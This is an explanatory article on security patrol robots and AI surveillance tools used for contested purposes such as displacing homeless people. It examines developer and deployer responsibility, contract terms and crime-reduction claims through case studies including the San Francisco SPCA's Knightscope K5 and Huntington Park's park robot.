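# Safety robots and AI systems used for contested social purposes

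## Developers, deployers and the purpose of a tool

Safety robots and AI safety systems monitor a place, a vehicle or a group of people and report what they detect. Some are security robots, which patrol an area with cameras and other sensors and send alerts to human guards. Others combine cameras with software. License-plate readers, for example, record passing vehicles and make the records searchable by plate, place and time, and cab cameras detect when a driver looks at a phone. Companies market these products as protection against theft, assault and accidents. Customers have also used them to move homeless people on, discipline workers, and police streets and parks. Some people have protested these uses, while others have supported them because they wanted those results.

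The developer is the company that builds and supplies the robot or AI system. The deployer is the organization, such as a warehouse owner, trucking firm or city department, that uses the system and decides where, on whom and for what purpose. Affected people are those the system watches, warns, scores or displaces. They are usually not party to the contract, which is between the developer and the deployer. Under Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, the developer is the "provider", and a deployer is any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. One company can be both, for instance if it rents out robots and employs the staff who run them.

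Researchers have several names for affected people. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) calls them "AI subjects" and cites earlier work finding that the people AI systems harm are often third parties, not users. Robotics researchers use the term "incidentally copresent persons", which *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) applies to pedestrians who have to steer around a robot, people who work on the same street and bystanders. The usual models of how people come to accept a technology assume that they chose to use it, but people who encounter a robot on a sidewalk did not.

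### One robot in two places

Suppose a developer sells a patrol robot that can drive a set route, record video, detect a human figure, play a recorded warning and alert a guard. A storage company buys one and runs it at night inside a locked warehouse, where nobody should be. When the robot detects a figure, it plays the warning and alerts the guard, who checks the video and calls the police if there is an intruder.

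A year later the company moves the robot to the sidewalk outside, where a dozen people sleep. When it detects someone, it plays the warning and alerts the guard, who walks over and tells the person to leave. After a week of warnings every forty minutes, most of the people have gone elsewhere.

The move left the robot itself unchanged, but it changed the place, the target and the guard's follow-up. The camera now shows someone lying on ground the company may not even own, rather than a likely burglar. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, offer a vocabulary for recording such differences, which describes a use of AI by its domain, purpose, capability, deployer and subject. In this example, the domain, purpose and subject change while the capability and deployer stay the same. ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank in Washington,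 made a similar point in comments on US export guidance when it objected that "surveillance" describes how people use a product more than the product itself. This objection is narrower than the claim that technology is neutral.

The storage company might reply that its purpose never changed either, and that it put the robot outside to protect its doors. Behavior alone seldom settles such a dispute. In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) show what an auditor can infer from it. They define an action as being for a purpose if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose. They model the audited organization as a planner that moves from one situation to the next by choosing actions, and they score each action by how well it serves the purpose. The auditor then computes which plans have the highest expected total score, leaving out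 any steps the planner could drop without lowering it. If none of these plans contains the logged action, the action was not for that purpose. If at least one does, the action could have been for that purpose, but the auditor can't be certain because the same action can serve two purposes.

The test sometimes gives an answer for the robot. Suppose its route passes the loading doors and continues for forty meters along a blank wall where people sleep. Protecting the doors doesn't explain the last stretch, so the company needs another explanation for it. If people sleep against the doors themselves, the route doesn't show the company's purpose, and better evidence is what the company told its guards to do and which results its managers counted as success.

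### Three ways a safety tool comes to serve a contested end

Sometimes the contested effect is a side effect of the system's stated purpose, which is the use given in the developer's marketing or the deployer's announcement. The storage company sends the robot around the lot to protect its parked vans, and people who sleep along the fence leave because of the lights and the camera. Nobody planned for them to leave, but it was predictable. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) reviews earlier research which found that even incidental contact with a robot changes how non-users behave. Cameras have an effect of their own, even when the robot's purpose is to collect trash. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025) reports that fourteen people raised privacy concerns when researchers asked passers-by about robotic trash barrels.

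Repurposing, by contrast, means using a system, or the data it collects, for something other than its stated purpose. If the company moves the warehouse robot outside to clear the sidewalk, it has repurposed the machine. If it leaves the robot where it is but searches the video for warehouse staff who take long breaks, it has repurposed only the data, and an outsider could not tell. In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Koops (2021) defines the gradual form of repurposing as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore contestable change in what a data-processing system properly does. Each step looks like a small extension of the last, so the debate that a new system would have provoked may never take place. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that people should expect repurposing as normal because room to add functions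 is a core feature of algorithmic systems. If that is right, a developer cannot treat each instance as a surprise.

In other cases the developer builds the contested function at a customer's request. The storage company pays for software that distinguishes a person lying down from one walking, and for a recorded message to go with it. The developer then knows what the function is for, and cannot blame the customer for departing from the product's design. The customer may also count as a provider, since the EU definition includes a body that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that deciding how much control over outsourced development is enough to qualify requires careful analysis.

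A deployment can shift between these situations. If the storage company notices that the fence line is empty and extends the patrol for that reason, the side effect has become a purpose. Loose wording makes this shift hard to spot, and "security" is at least as broad a term as "communication", which *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) uses as an example. A company that collects email addresses for "communication" can use them for both billing and marketing, even though most users strongly prefer that the word mean billing.

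A developer's responsibility for a deployer's conduct depends partly on what the developer could have foreseen. In February 2026 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published guidance on responsible AI that includes a hypothetical case. A developer sells software that analyzes workers' emails, messages and camera images and flags, among other things, frequent negative statements about the employer. One buyer, which has a record of unlawful union busting, uses the software to identify and dismiss suspected organizers. An academic institution obtains the same software to study productivity, then also monitors its own employees without their consent. The OECD concludes that the developer contributed to the harm at the first buyer, because the intended use was likely to cause harm, the design lacked safeguards and the buyer's record was a warning. It concludes that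 the developer did not contribute to the harm at the academic institution, because the declared use looked harmless. The second conclusion is debatable, since the product lacked the same safeguards in both sales.

### Why "contested"

Calling a contested use "misuse" assumes that it is wrong, which is the point in dispute. In the sidewalk example, employees who open the warehouse at six in the morning may feel safer with a clear doorway. Neighbors may have asked the city for months to clear it, and the police may be glad to get fewer calls. The people who left have lost a place to sleep and perhaps some of their belongings. All of them can agree on what the robot did and still disagree about whether the result was good and whether the company was entitled to bring it about.

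Even critics of surveillance technology accept some of the arguments for it. The U.S. State Department's *Draft U.S. Government Guidance for the Export of Hardware, Software and Technology* (2019), which urges exporters to respect human rights, accepts that products with surveillance capabilities can do a great deal for a country's economy, defense and social wellbeing. Koops asks why writers call a system's expansion "function creep" rather than "innovation". Passers-by's comments about the trash barrels were similarly divided, with some about robots getting in the way of homeless people and others about robots helping them.

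A contested use can still be lawful or unlawful, and one side can have a much better argument than the other.

### What a developer can do to limit use

A developer that objects to what happened on the sidewalk has several ways to prevent or stop it. Each depends on information that often only the deployer has.

| Means | How it limits use | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing customers | The developer refuses a sale or examines a risky one more closely | Who the buyer is, its record, and what it probably wants the system for |
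| Contract terms | One buyer agrees to particular places, uses or follow-up | The planned deployment in enough detail to write it down, and later whether the buyer kept to it |
| Acceptable-use policy | General rules forbid certain uses to all customers | Which harmful uses are likely, and when one occurs |
| Technical restriction | The product lacks a function or blocks it | Which operations separate the unwanted use from the wanted one |
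| Audit log | The system records who used it, when and for what stated reason | What the entries correspond to in the world |
| Suspension or repossession | The developer cuts off service or takes the machine back | That a breach occurred, and what else fails when the system stops |

Choosing customers is the earliest step and requires the most foresight. The OECD guidance recommends setting criteria to flag high-risk sales, checking those sales further before approving them, and refusing them where the risk of misuse is significant. ITIF told the State Department that many companies are unable to judge whether a foreign government agency is likely to use a product to violate human rights. Public bodies are hard to screen in any case, and OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, criticizes the OECD guidance for not naming governments as potential "mis-users".

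An acceptable-use policy is a developer's published or contractual set of rules on what customers may do with its product. Developers make the rules binding by writing them into terms of service or licenses. A model card, the information sheet for a model, may also list unsuitable uses, but no one can enforce it as a contract. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) examined the policies of 30 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies adapt. Only seven of the policies explicitly prohibited surveillance, and developers rarely disclosed how they enforced any of their rules. A robot maker that prohibited harassment would have trouble enforcing the rule, because it would first have to learn what the robot was doing on the sidewalk and then decide whether playing a recorded warning at three in the morning was harassment.

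A technical restriction is built into the product, so unlike a contractual promise, it works without the customer's goodwill. *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) precisely states the limits of such restrictions for cryptographic keys. A mechanism can check an operation but not the reason for it. A $50 payment to a given merchant, for example, may settle an invoice or pay a bribe. The paper therefore distinguishes the set of operations that a mechanism permits for a purpose P, written A(P), from the set its issuer intends to allow, I(P). The restriction is sound if A(P) ⊆ I(P), meaning it permits nothing unintended, and complete if A(P) ⊇ I(P), meaning it permits everything the issuer intended. A virtual fence that keeps the patrol robot on the company's lot could be unsound because it lets the robot wake people who sleep just inside the boundary, and incomplete because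 it stops the robot from reaching a second warehouse across the road.

Mittal and Thakkar also separate three strengths of guarantee, which carry over loosely to machines. A limit can make the unwanted operation infeasible, as when the developer leaves out the loudspeaker. It can rely on a trusted component to block the operation, as the virtual fence does. Or it can allow the operation but make it traceable to someone afterward, as an audit log does. The limit that Tschantz and colleagues found applies here too, so a log can rule out a purpose but cannot confirm one. The "stated reason" in an entry is whatever the operator typed. If the log stays on the deployer's servers, the developer may never read it.

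Suspending service puts pressure on a customer only while the customer still needs something from the developer. The OECD suggests that after a sale, a developer can withhold support, updates or the servers on which the system runs. A developer that rents out its robots can also take them back, but one that has sold a machine able to run on its own can do little except sue. The OECD treats ending the relationship as a last resort and asks companies to consider the social harm of leaving, which for a safety product may include the loss of the protection the customer paid for.

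All of these means are weakened because knowledge is split between the developer, who understands the machine, and the deployer, who understands the place where it is used. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) gives the deployer the part of risk management that concerns the context of a specific use, provided that the developer has supplied adequate information about risks and a system the deployer can adapt. In practice, each party may look only at its own part. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a 2023 paper by Widder and Nafus, based on interviews with engineers, found that people took responsibility only for the components under their direct control. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the outcome as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which supplier and customer can each plausibly blame the other. One remedy,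 proposed in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), is to divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. But if responsibility grows with what a developer knows, developers have a reason not to investigate risks, unless they are also held responsible for what they could have found out.

### Questions to ask of a case

The first question about a contested use is what the developer sold and for what stated purpose. Marketing, contracts and public announcements usually answer this, though they do not always agree. The second is what the deployer did with the system, including where, to whom and with what follow-up. Accounts of intent often conflict, so it helps to establish the conduct first and then set each party's explanation beside it. The third is whether the developer's rules covered that use and, if so, what they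 said about it.

Companies seldom tell the public about incidents involving their AI systems. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings the companies involved made to the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Those filings need only cover what a reasonable investor would consider important, so a company would rarely have to report that a dozen people had left a sidewalk.

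Some uses have not ended. Others may have ended because the developer enforced its rules, the deployer gave in to complaints, a court or regulator stepped in, or a contract ran out.

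## An animal shelter's patrol robot and the people camped outside, San Francisco 2017

In early November 2017 the San Francisco SPCA, an animal welfare charity, began a trial of a rented security robot at its shelter in the city's Mission District. The charity's campus fills a block in a mostly industrial area with frequent car break-ins, according to local television station KTVU's *SF SPCA's robot security scaled back after criticism*, and people were living in tents nearby. Burglars had broken into the building twice, and employees were fed up with harassment and catcalls, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported. The SPCA's president, Jennifer Scarlett, also told the San Francisco Business Times that needles, tents and bikes had made the sidewalks unusable, according to Fox News' *San Francisco SPCA deploys robot security guard*.

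The neighborhood news site Mission Local (2017) reported that the SPCA already employed two human guards. The SPCA set no end date for the robot's trial. Its spokeswoman, Krista Maloney, said that whether the robot stayed would depend on how many crimes were reported before and after it arrived, and on how people responded.

### How the K5 works

The robot was a K5, made by Knightscope, a startup in Mountain View, California. It is five feet tall, three feet wide and roughly egg-shaped. It moves at about three miles an hour and does not chase or restrain anyone. The SPCA covered it in pictures of cats and dogs and named it K9.

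Knightscope's *Form 1-K Annual Report* for 2017, a filing with the US securities regulator, describes how the K5 works. The robot drives inside a virtual boundary, either at random or on a set patrol pattern, and uses lasers, ultrasonic sensors and wheel sensors to steer around people and cars. After two to three hours it returns to its charging pad, recharges for about 20 minutes while still operating, and then resumes its patrol. Its cameras film in all directions, day and night. Software reads license plates and can flag a vehicle that has stood in one place for more than 24 hours. The robot also alerts the customer in real time when it detects a person on the premises. The customer can watch live video in a web browser and speak through the robot or play recorded messages.

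Knightscope's filing lists a person spotted at a specific time in a particular location as an example of an abnormal event. On a public sidewalk, nearly every such alert would concern someone with a right to be there. It is unclear whether the SPCA turned that alert on. Hoodline's *SPCA Hires Security Robot to Patrol Mission Campus* (2017) reports that the robot recorded audio and video around the clock and that the SPCA planned to pass evidence of crime to the police.

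KTVU and Fox News give the robot's weight as 300 pounds, the Los Angeles Times and Mission Local as 400, and Knightscope's filing as 398. The lowest figure probably comes from an older specification, since *New "K"night Watchman*, Durham's earlier alumni profile of the company's founder, also gives 300. Reports put the rent at $6 or $7 an hour. Knightscope's average revenue of $5,000 per robot per month works out at just under $7 for each hour of the month. Morris (2017) pointed out in *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry* that the city's minimum wage was then $14 an hour. Scarlett said that hiring people to do the same rounds would cost too much.

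### From the sidewalk to the parking lot

The robot patrolled the SPCA's parking lot and the public sidewalks around the campus. One early complaint came from Fran Taylor, a local transit advocate. She was walking her dog when the robot came toward them, and the dog barked and lunged on its leash. Taylor shouted at SPCA staff to get the machine off the sidewalk. The robot stopped five or six feet away, according to Mission Local, or ten feet away, according to Fox News. She then wrote to the SPCA that the robot had invaded pedestrians' space. Maloney said at the time that other feedback had been "overwhelmingly positive".

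Scarlett said that people setting up a camp had thrown a tarp over the robot, knocked it over and put barbecue sauce on its sensors. The Los Angeles Times reported that an attacker nearly toppled it and that someone allegedly smeared it with feces. A Knightscope executive told KTVU that a K5 sounds an alarm and alerts an operations center when someone tries to hold it still.

The city's Public Works department then emailed the SPCA to say that the robot was operating in the public right-of-way without a permit, and the charity faced a penalty of up to $1,000 a day if that continued. The San Francisco Business Times reported the order on December 8. The SPCA referred the matter to Knightscope and confined the robot to the parking lot, according to Hoodline's *Not OK, Computer* (2017).

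By then the story had spread well beyond San Francisco. Newsweek announced in a headline that a robot was waging war on the homeless. Business Insider's *Robots are being used to deter homeless people from setting up camp* collected Twitter reactions. The National Law Center on Homelessness and Poverty accused the SPCA of a lack of compassion, while other users praised the robot for cleaning up the streets. One mocked the city for rebuking a machine that had reduced needles and crime.

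The SPCA said it received hundreds of messages encouraging violence and vandalism against the shelter, and reported two acts of vandalism. It suspended the program on December 14, less than a week after the Business Times article and little more than a month into the trial. Scarlett called for a "more fully informed, consensus-oriented, local approach" to such machines.

### What the SPCA and Knightscope said about intent

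The SPCA's account of what it wanted changed as criticism grew.

| When | Who | What they said | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November, before the city's order | Maloney, SPCA spokeswoman | The robot was working: graffiti, car break-ins and encampments around the lot had all decreased | Mission Local |
| Early December | Scarlett, SPCA president | "I find the robot much easier to navigate than an encampment" | Fox News |
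| Early December | Maloney | Because of the encampments, staff could not always use the sidewalks safely | Business Insider |
| Mid-December, after the outcry | Scarlett | The aim was to prevent burglary and other crime, "not to disrupt homeless people"; the SPCA's words had been "ill-chosen" | Los Angeles Times |
| Mid-December, after the outcry | Knightscope | The robot "was not brought in to clear" the area of homeless people | Morris |

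The earlier remarks are better evidence of what the SPCA thought, because nobody was yet threatening it. They show that its managers were pleased to see the tents go, but not that they had rented the robot to remove them. Scarlett had a strong motive for her later denial, though parts of it match what the SPCA had said before the outcry. In November, Mission Local had already given break-ins and graffiti as the reason for the trial, and Maloney named reported crime as the measure of success. The SPCA also had a record of helping homeless people. It ran free clinics for their pets twice a month, as Scarlett pointed out in a statement quoted in *Security robot terminated after being accused of harassing homeless people* (White, 2017).

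Patrolling the sidewalks could protect employees walking to their cars and also make the sidewalks unpleasant to sleep on, so the robot's route does not show what the SPCA intended. The stated purpose of safety does not show this either, because Maloney described the encampments themselves as a safety problem. Most likely, the SPCA rented the robot because of crime, saw the tents as part of the same problem, and counted their disappearance as a success until the public objected. If so, Scarlett's denial is accurate about why the trial began but leaves out how the SPCA judged its results.

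Knightscope's denial is weak evidence about the robot's purpose, because the SPCA, its customer, chose that purpose. The company called the accusations "sensationalized reports" and defended the SPCA's right to protect its property, employees and visitors. It cited the SPCA's own report of fewer car break-ins as support.

Later summaries often omit the dispute. Fox News wrote, without attribution, that terrifying homeless people was part of the robot's objective. According to *Incident 261* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, the SPCA deployed the robot to "ward off homeless people". An automated classification on the same page labels the harm unintentional.

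### What happened to the tents and the break-ins

KTVU reported that a fairly large campsite had disappeared and that a single tent remained, across the street, where the robot did not patrol. That tent suggests that at least some people had moved a short distance rather than left the area, though KTVU did not trace where the others went. Scarlett said that fewer cars had been broken into since the robot arrived, but that she could not tell whether the robot was the cause.

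Homeless people disagreed about the robot. Some told local reporters that they felt targeted. A man named Kevin told KTVU that the robot was weird and its sound was "kind of irritating", and that his dog had barked at it for about a week before getting used to it. The Guardian, in an article excerpted in the AI Incident Database, reported that some treated it as a friend and called it "R2-D2 Two", while people in tents within its range called it the "anti-homeless robot".

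A trial like this one cannot show that the robot caused either change, partly because a month is too short for events this rare. Maloney called the decrease in break-ins "significant" but gave no numbers. If break-ins averaged eight a month, for example, and happened independently of one another, the monthly count would have a standard deviation of √8, or about 2.8. Five in one month and eleven in another would be ordinary variation, even if the robot had no effect.

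The SPCA also started the trial because crime had risen. Organizations tend to buy protection after a bad spell, and bad spells often ease by themselves, so a before-and-after comparison is likely to overstate how well the protection worked. Reported crime is an imperfect measure too, because a robot that films all day may lead staff to report incidents they would once have missed.

A comparison site would have helped with some of this. If break-ins fell from eight to four at the SPCA, and from eight to five on a similar block without a robot over the same month, the robot's estimated effect would be the difference between the two drops, or one break-in rather than four. Counts from the neighboring streets would also have shown whether thieves and campers had moved there. Maloney said the SPCA planned to compare reported crimes at its own site before and after the robot's arrival.

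The city's encampment clearances are a strong alternative explanation for the tents' disappearance. San Francisco had spent the summer clearing camps across the Mission, a process it called "resolution", in which staff offered people somewhere to go, such as a shelter called a Navigation Center. According to city memos described by the local news site 48 Hills, 87 percent of the neighborhood's encampments had been resolved by August 9 and all of them by September 20. New camps kept appearing, however. According to Street Sheet's *No Resolution for SF's Tent Encampments*, published by San Francisco's Coalition on Homelessness, "re-encampment prevention teams" of outreach workers, Public Works staff and police visited the cleared areas. The camp outside the SPCA may have been one of the new ones, in which case a visit from such a team could have emptied the sidewalk in November without the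 robot.

It is still plausible that the robot had an effect on the tents. A large machine that films passers-by and hums at night is an obvious reason to sleep somewhere else, and the attack with the tarp and the sauce suggests that some campers wanted it gone. But there is not enough evidence to estimate the size of any effect. The only evidence for the claim about break-ins is the SPCA's own statement.

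### What Knightscope's contract allows

Knightscope rents its robots under a standard contract, the *Machine-as-a-Service Subscription Agreement*. The company has posted at least two versions, one undated and one from 2021. Neither is the contract that the SPCA signed in 2017, which may have differed. Both incorporate separate online terms for the software, and a customer's order form overrides the standard text where the two conflict. The posted versions still show what kinds of conduct the company has thought worth regulating.

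The customer may use the robot "for Customer's internal business purposes only", which may include guarding the premises of its own clients. This restriction mainly stops customers from renting the robot out or running a rival service with it. Keeping a shelter's doorway clear of tents would count as an internal business purpose, as would almost anything else an organization does on its own account.

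Knightscope's agreement bars customers from modifying the robot, reverse-engineering it, sublicensing it, removing its logos or using it to develop a competing product. Every specific restriction protects the company's property or market. The agreement does not mention harassment, intimidation, the displacement of homeless people or any other social purpose that a customer must avoid. Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs, has stricter terms that forbid intimidation.

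The clauses that come closest to protecting bystanders require the customer to obey all applicable laws in using the robot, pay any fines, handle the machine in a "careful and proper manner" and follow Knightscope's instructions on its use. Knightscope could therefore forbid a particular patrol by instruction, without changing the contract. The duty to obey the law gives people on a sidewalk no protection beyond what the law already provides, so the contract does not forbid driving a camera past a sleeping person every half hour unless a law does.

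Knightscope can terminate for a material breach only if it gives written notice and the customer fails to fix the problem within 30 days under the undated version or 60 days under the 2021 version. These terms would have given the company little basis to act in the San Francisco case. The SPCA's breach would have been the missing permit, which it fixed well within either deadline by moving the robot into the parking lot.

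Knightscope has a strong remedy once a contract ends, because it never sells the machine. The robot and software remain its "exclusive property", the customer must return the robot, and a customer that loses the contract through its own breach still owes the remaining rent. The company also runs a center that monitors its robots around the clock, with alerts about charging, software, navigation and temperature, but the agreement gives it less scope to examine what the robots do to people. The customer owns the video and audio, and Knightscope may use them only to provide and improve its service, or to help with an investigation if the customer asks. Those uses do not easily cover checking how a customer treats the people on its sidewalk.

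The 2021 version lets Knightscope cancel earlier, at its sole discretion, within 30 days of a site survey that finds the location unsuitable. The contract doesn't define "suitable", so the company could refuse a sidewalk where people sleep, but it isn't required to consider them. The same version requires joint marketing, including a press release, and makes the customer pay for repairs after the first act of vandalism, which gives the customer a financial reason to avoid provoking the neighbors.

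### How the patrol ended

The city's order concerned the robot's location, not its purpose. San Francisco Public Works warns that anyone who occupies the public right-of-way without a permit may face fines of up to $1,000 a day, and the rule applies regardless of purpose. KTVU reported that the SPCA could send the robot back to the sidewalks once it had a permit, so the city had not ruled out further patrols past the tents. The order did not apply to the parking lot, where the robot could continue filming.

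San Francisco had no rule written specifically for security robots. Norman Yee, a city supervisor, was working on legislation about sidewalk robots, but it covered delivery robots, not security robots. The city code, as American Legal Publishing now lists it, requires a permit to test "emerging technology devices" on public rights-of-way.

Publicity, rather than an order from any authority, led the SPCA to take the robot out of its own lot after a week of angry messages and two acts of vandalism. That makes the outcome a poor model of accountability, whatever one thinks of the patrol. The attention was also a matter of luck. Maloney had told Mission Local and Hoodline in November that encampments had decreased, and no comparable outcry followed. The outcry came in December, after the Business Times reported the city's order and Scarlett's remark about navigating an encampment in the same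 story. If the SPCA had spoken only of burglaries, the robot might have stayed in the lot for as long as the charity wanted to rent it.

The criticism did not obviously hurt the developer. In a January 2018 letter to investors, Knightscope (2018) discussed its "well publicized 'incidents'" of the previous year without naming the SPCA. Its chief executive, William Santana Li, wrote that the media exposure from each one had brought in a significant number of new sales leads. Cities later rented K5s too, but many such programs did not last. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution Is Short Circuiting* reports that at least 13 of 21 security robot deployments since 2015 have ended.

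In the letter, Li also announced a "strict and lengthy" process for vetting customers and locations before deployment, and said that sales staff could now turn business away. He explained that the company had lost accounts through poor uses of the technology, unreasonable clients and overselling. The test for refusing a customer was whether the business would be viable in the long term, and Li did not mention the people a robot might displace.

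## Patrol robots hired by cities and police

When a city or police department rents a security robot, it spends public money, and residents can request the records. That makes these programs easier to study than private ones, though how and why they ended is often unclear.

In August 2026 the nonprofit newsroom Proof News published, with 404 Media, its count of US security robot deployments. It found at least 21 since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended. Reporters searched news articles and contacted the contract holders, which included malls and office campuses as well as public bodies. Knightscope, the maker of the K5 robot used at the San Francisco shelter, had the most contracts and most of the cancellations.

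The count is far from complete. Knightscope alone had 23 clients at the end of 2020, according to a June 2021 NBC News article reposted in UltraTaco's forum post *autonomous security robots roaming the streets*. Programs that make the news are easier to count, and accidents get more coverage than years of routine patrols. Still, the share that ended is plausible. A Knightscope executive told NBC that the company retained 85% of its clients. If that is a yearly rate, about 62% of clients would leave within six years (1 − 0.85⁶ ≈ 0.62), the same share as 13 out of 21.

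### Huntington Park's "RoboCop"

The police department of Huntington Park, a small city south of downtown Los Angeles, was the first to hire a robot directly from Knightscope. In June 2019 the city put a K5 in Salt Lake Park, a 23-acre park with ball fields and a recreation center, after residents raised concerns about safety there. The city skipped competitive bidding because Knightscope was the "sole source" of the K5, according to MuckRock's *Is the new officer policing your local beat actually a robot?*

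JPat Brown of MuckRock, a site that files public records requests, obtained the police department's proposal to the mayor and council. According to MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new “RoboCop” stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates*, the police wrote that the K5 could "differentiate between a harmless passer-by and potential criminal". The robot could detect faces, license plates and smartphones, check each against a "blacklist" and alert the police to a match.

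EFF, a digital rights group, reported that the proposal described identifying phones by their MAC address, a code each device broadcasts. Knightscope wrote in a blog post quoted by EFF that the robot logged Wi-Fi devices within nearly 500 feet and recorded how long each stayed and how often it had been there recently. Police could view or download the robot's data for two weeks, according to *What the Watchbot Sees*, a summary of another records request.

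The released records contained no criteria for putting anyone on the blacklist. The city supplied its general policy on public video surveillance, but when Brown asked for training material on using and sharing the robot's data, including the legal standard police had to meet before using it, the city replied that no such document existed (Brown, 2019, *Knightscope Contracts/Communications*).

The records show that the robot could do much more than the police said they used it for. In 2021 the police chief, Cosme Lozano, told NBC that his department did not use the license-plate reader, thermal scanning or phone scanning because it had not adequately evaluated them. Officers rarely watched the live video because constant viewing would use up a monthly allowance of 100 gigabytes. Lozano's reported remarks did not mention face recognition, so they don't establish whether police ever used it.

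When a fight broke out in the park's parking lot in 2019, a visitor named Cogo Guebara ran to the robot, which had "POLICE" written on its body, and repeatedly pushed its emergency button. The robot played a message telling her to step out of the way, then continued along its route, at times asking visitors to keep the park clean. Her companion called 911. NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) reported that the button called Knightscope instead of the police, and that only Knightscope could see the live video at the time. Lozano said the department had put up no signs explaining the robot because it did not want to advertise features that were not yet connected.

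Knightscope saw an advantage in the public's uncertainty about what its robots could do. Its executive vice president, Stacy Stephens, told NBC that people might imagine all sorts of abilities and decide to go somewhere else. But a visitor in an emergency can also believe that a robot has abilities it lacks.

### The claimed 46% fall in crime reports

The best-known evidence that patrol robots reduce crime comes from this park. The police gave the city council an analysis comparing June to December 2018, before the robot arrived, with the same months of 2019. Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020) reproduces the analysis.

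| Police activity at Salt Lake Park | June–December 2018 | June–December 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded entries | 277 | 249 | −10% |
| Crime or incident reports | 48 | 26 | −46% |
| Arrests | 11 | 14 | +27% |
| Citations | 120 | 38 | −68% |

Chance probably does not explain the fall in reports. If reports were independent and equally likely in either year, the 74 reports would split about 37 a year, with a standard deviation of √(74 × ½ × ½), or 4.3. The 2018 count is 2.6 standard deviations above 37. Something probably changed in the park, but the police had no comparison site or earlier years to help show what it was.

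Construction is one possible explanation. NBC found that work on a new aquatics center had blocked the path and reduced the robot's patrol of the park's north end, and the work may also have kept visitors away. Officers may also have changed how they worked. The K5 does not write citations, so the fall in citations from 120 to 38 could mean that officers spent less time enforcing rules in the park and therefore came across fewer incidents to report. As in San Francisco, the robot arrived amid worries about safety, and a temporary rise in incidents might have ended without it.

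The other figures are also hard to credit to the robot. The police described the 10% drop as a drop in "calls for service", but the entries included work that officers started themselves. If each report, arrest and citation was a separate entry, the remaining entries rose from 98 to 171. Arrests went up, but Lozano could name few that the robot had led to, and his examples were people who had attacked it. The police also wrote that the K5 had operated "at full capacity" in these months, although alerts from its emergency button did not reach them.

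Knightscope nevertheless published the figures in a press release headlined "Knightscope Credited for Reducing Crime" (Knightscope, 2021). Nunez repeated the 46% figure without any caveat in *Can robots help keep us safe?*, a Knightscope-sponsored article on National Geographic's website. A parks organization in northern California later chose a K5 partly because of Lozano's account of his experience, according to Knightscope (2022).

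Huntington Park itself was satisfied with the robot. In July 2021 the council voted 5–0 at a 21-minute meeting to renew the contract for two years. The minutes from the City of Huntington Park (2021) list residents' comments on parking and an event permit, but none on the robot. In 2024 the police renewed for a sixth year, and Knightscope quoted Lozano as saying that the robot had improved "the perception of our community". A snack bar worker gave some support for this in 2019, when he told NBC that he felt more comfortable walking to his car at night and that parents felt secure enough to leave their children in the park.

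### Other evidence on crime

Evidence from private sites has similar gaps. After a landlord put a K5 in a 1,000-unit apartment complex in Las Vegas, Knightscope claimed a "significant drop in 911 calls". A police spokesman said he could not attribute the drop to the robot, which was part of a broader program against crime. The landlord's spokeswoman said there had been no dramatic change since the robot arrived, though she thought it helped keep the complex safe. In Denver, the firm that manages the LoDo Towers brought robots into the property's two garages in October 2022 after a rise in break-ins. The firm told TribLive that car thefts and vandalism had since fallen by more than 70%.

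Knightscope also publishes a list of successes at unnamed clients, including one whose incidents fell from 20 a month to one in a year. Stephens told NBC that nearly all clients wanted the details kept private, so outsiders can't check these claims. NBC Washington's *Security Robots Expand Across US, With Few Tangible Results* noted that the company offered little public evidence for its slogan that the robots "predict and prevent crime".

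The case that robots' recordings help after a crime is stronger. Knightscope's list includes a hit-and-run in which video helped police find the car. But a fixed camera might have recorded the same thing, and a recording helps only if someone follows it up. Hayward, a city near San Francisco, had clear footage of a man knocking over its K5 in a city garage in 2019, but nobody was arrested.

A single pilot is also too small to detect a modest effect. Salt Lake Park had about seven reports a month before the robot. If a robot cut crime by 20%, a study would need a period without the robot long enough to collect roughly 350 reports, and an equally long period with it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. In one such park, each period would last more than four years. A study of ten similar parks would take about ten months, with each park spending half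 that time with a robot and half without, preferably in random order. None of the cities described here ran such a test.

### Times Square, Dublin and Salem

New York's mayor at the time, Eric Adams, assigned a K5 to patrol the Times Square subway station overnight. Knutsson, a technology columnist for Fox News, recounts that officers had to accompany the robot and that it could not use stairs. The city let the pilot expire in 2024, by which time the robot was reportedly sitting unused in an empty storefront. City leaders did not answer Proof News' questions about why they had not renewed the pilot.

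Dublin, a suburb of Columbus, Ohio, started its own K5 on July 25, 2025 and ended the program on May 12, 2026. The robot patrolled the Rock Cress Parking Garage, where the local public radio station photographed it. 404 Media instead places it in a downtown park, which was the planned site for a second robot that the city paid for but never deployed. The radio station reported in Vugrincic (2026), *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*, that the robot had identified no criminal incidents, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests.

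Dublin paid $128,080 for the two robots for a year and expected $60,532 back from Knightscope. The remaining $67,548 is about $232 for each day that the one robot was in service, or just under $10 an hour around the clock. A city spokeswoman, Robyn Gray, said the technology "did not fully meet our operational needs".

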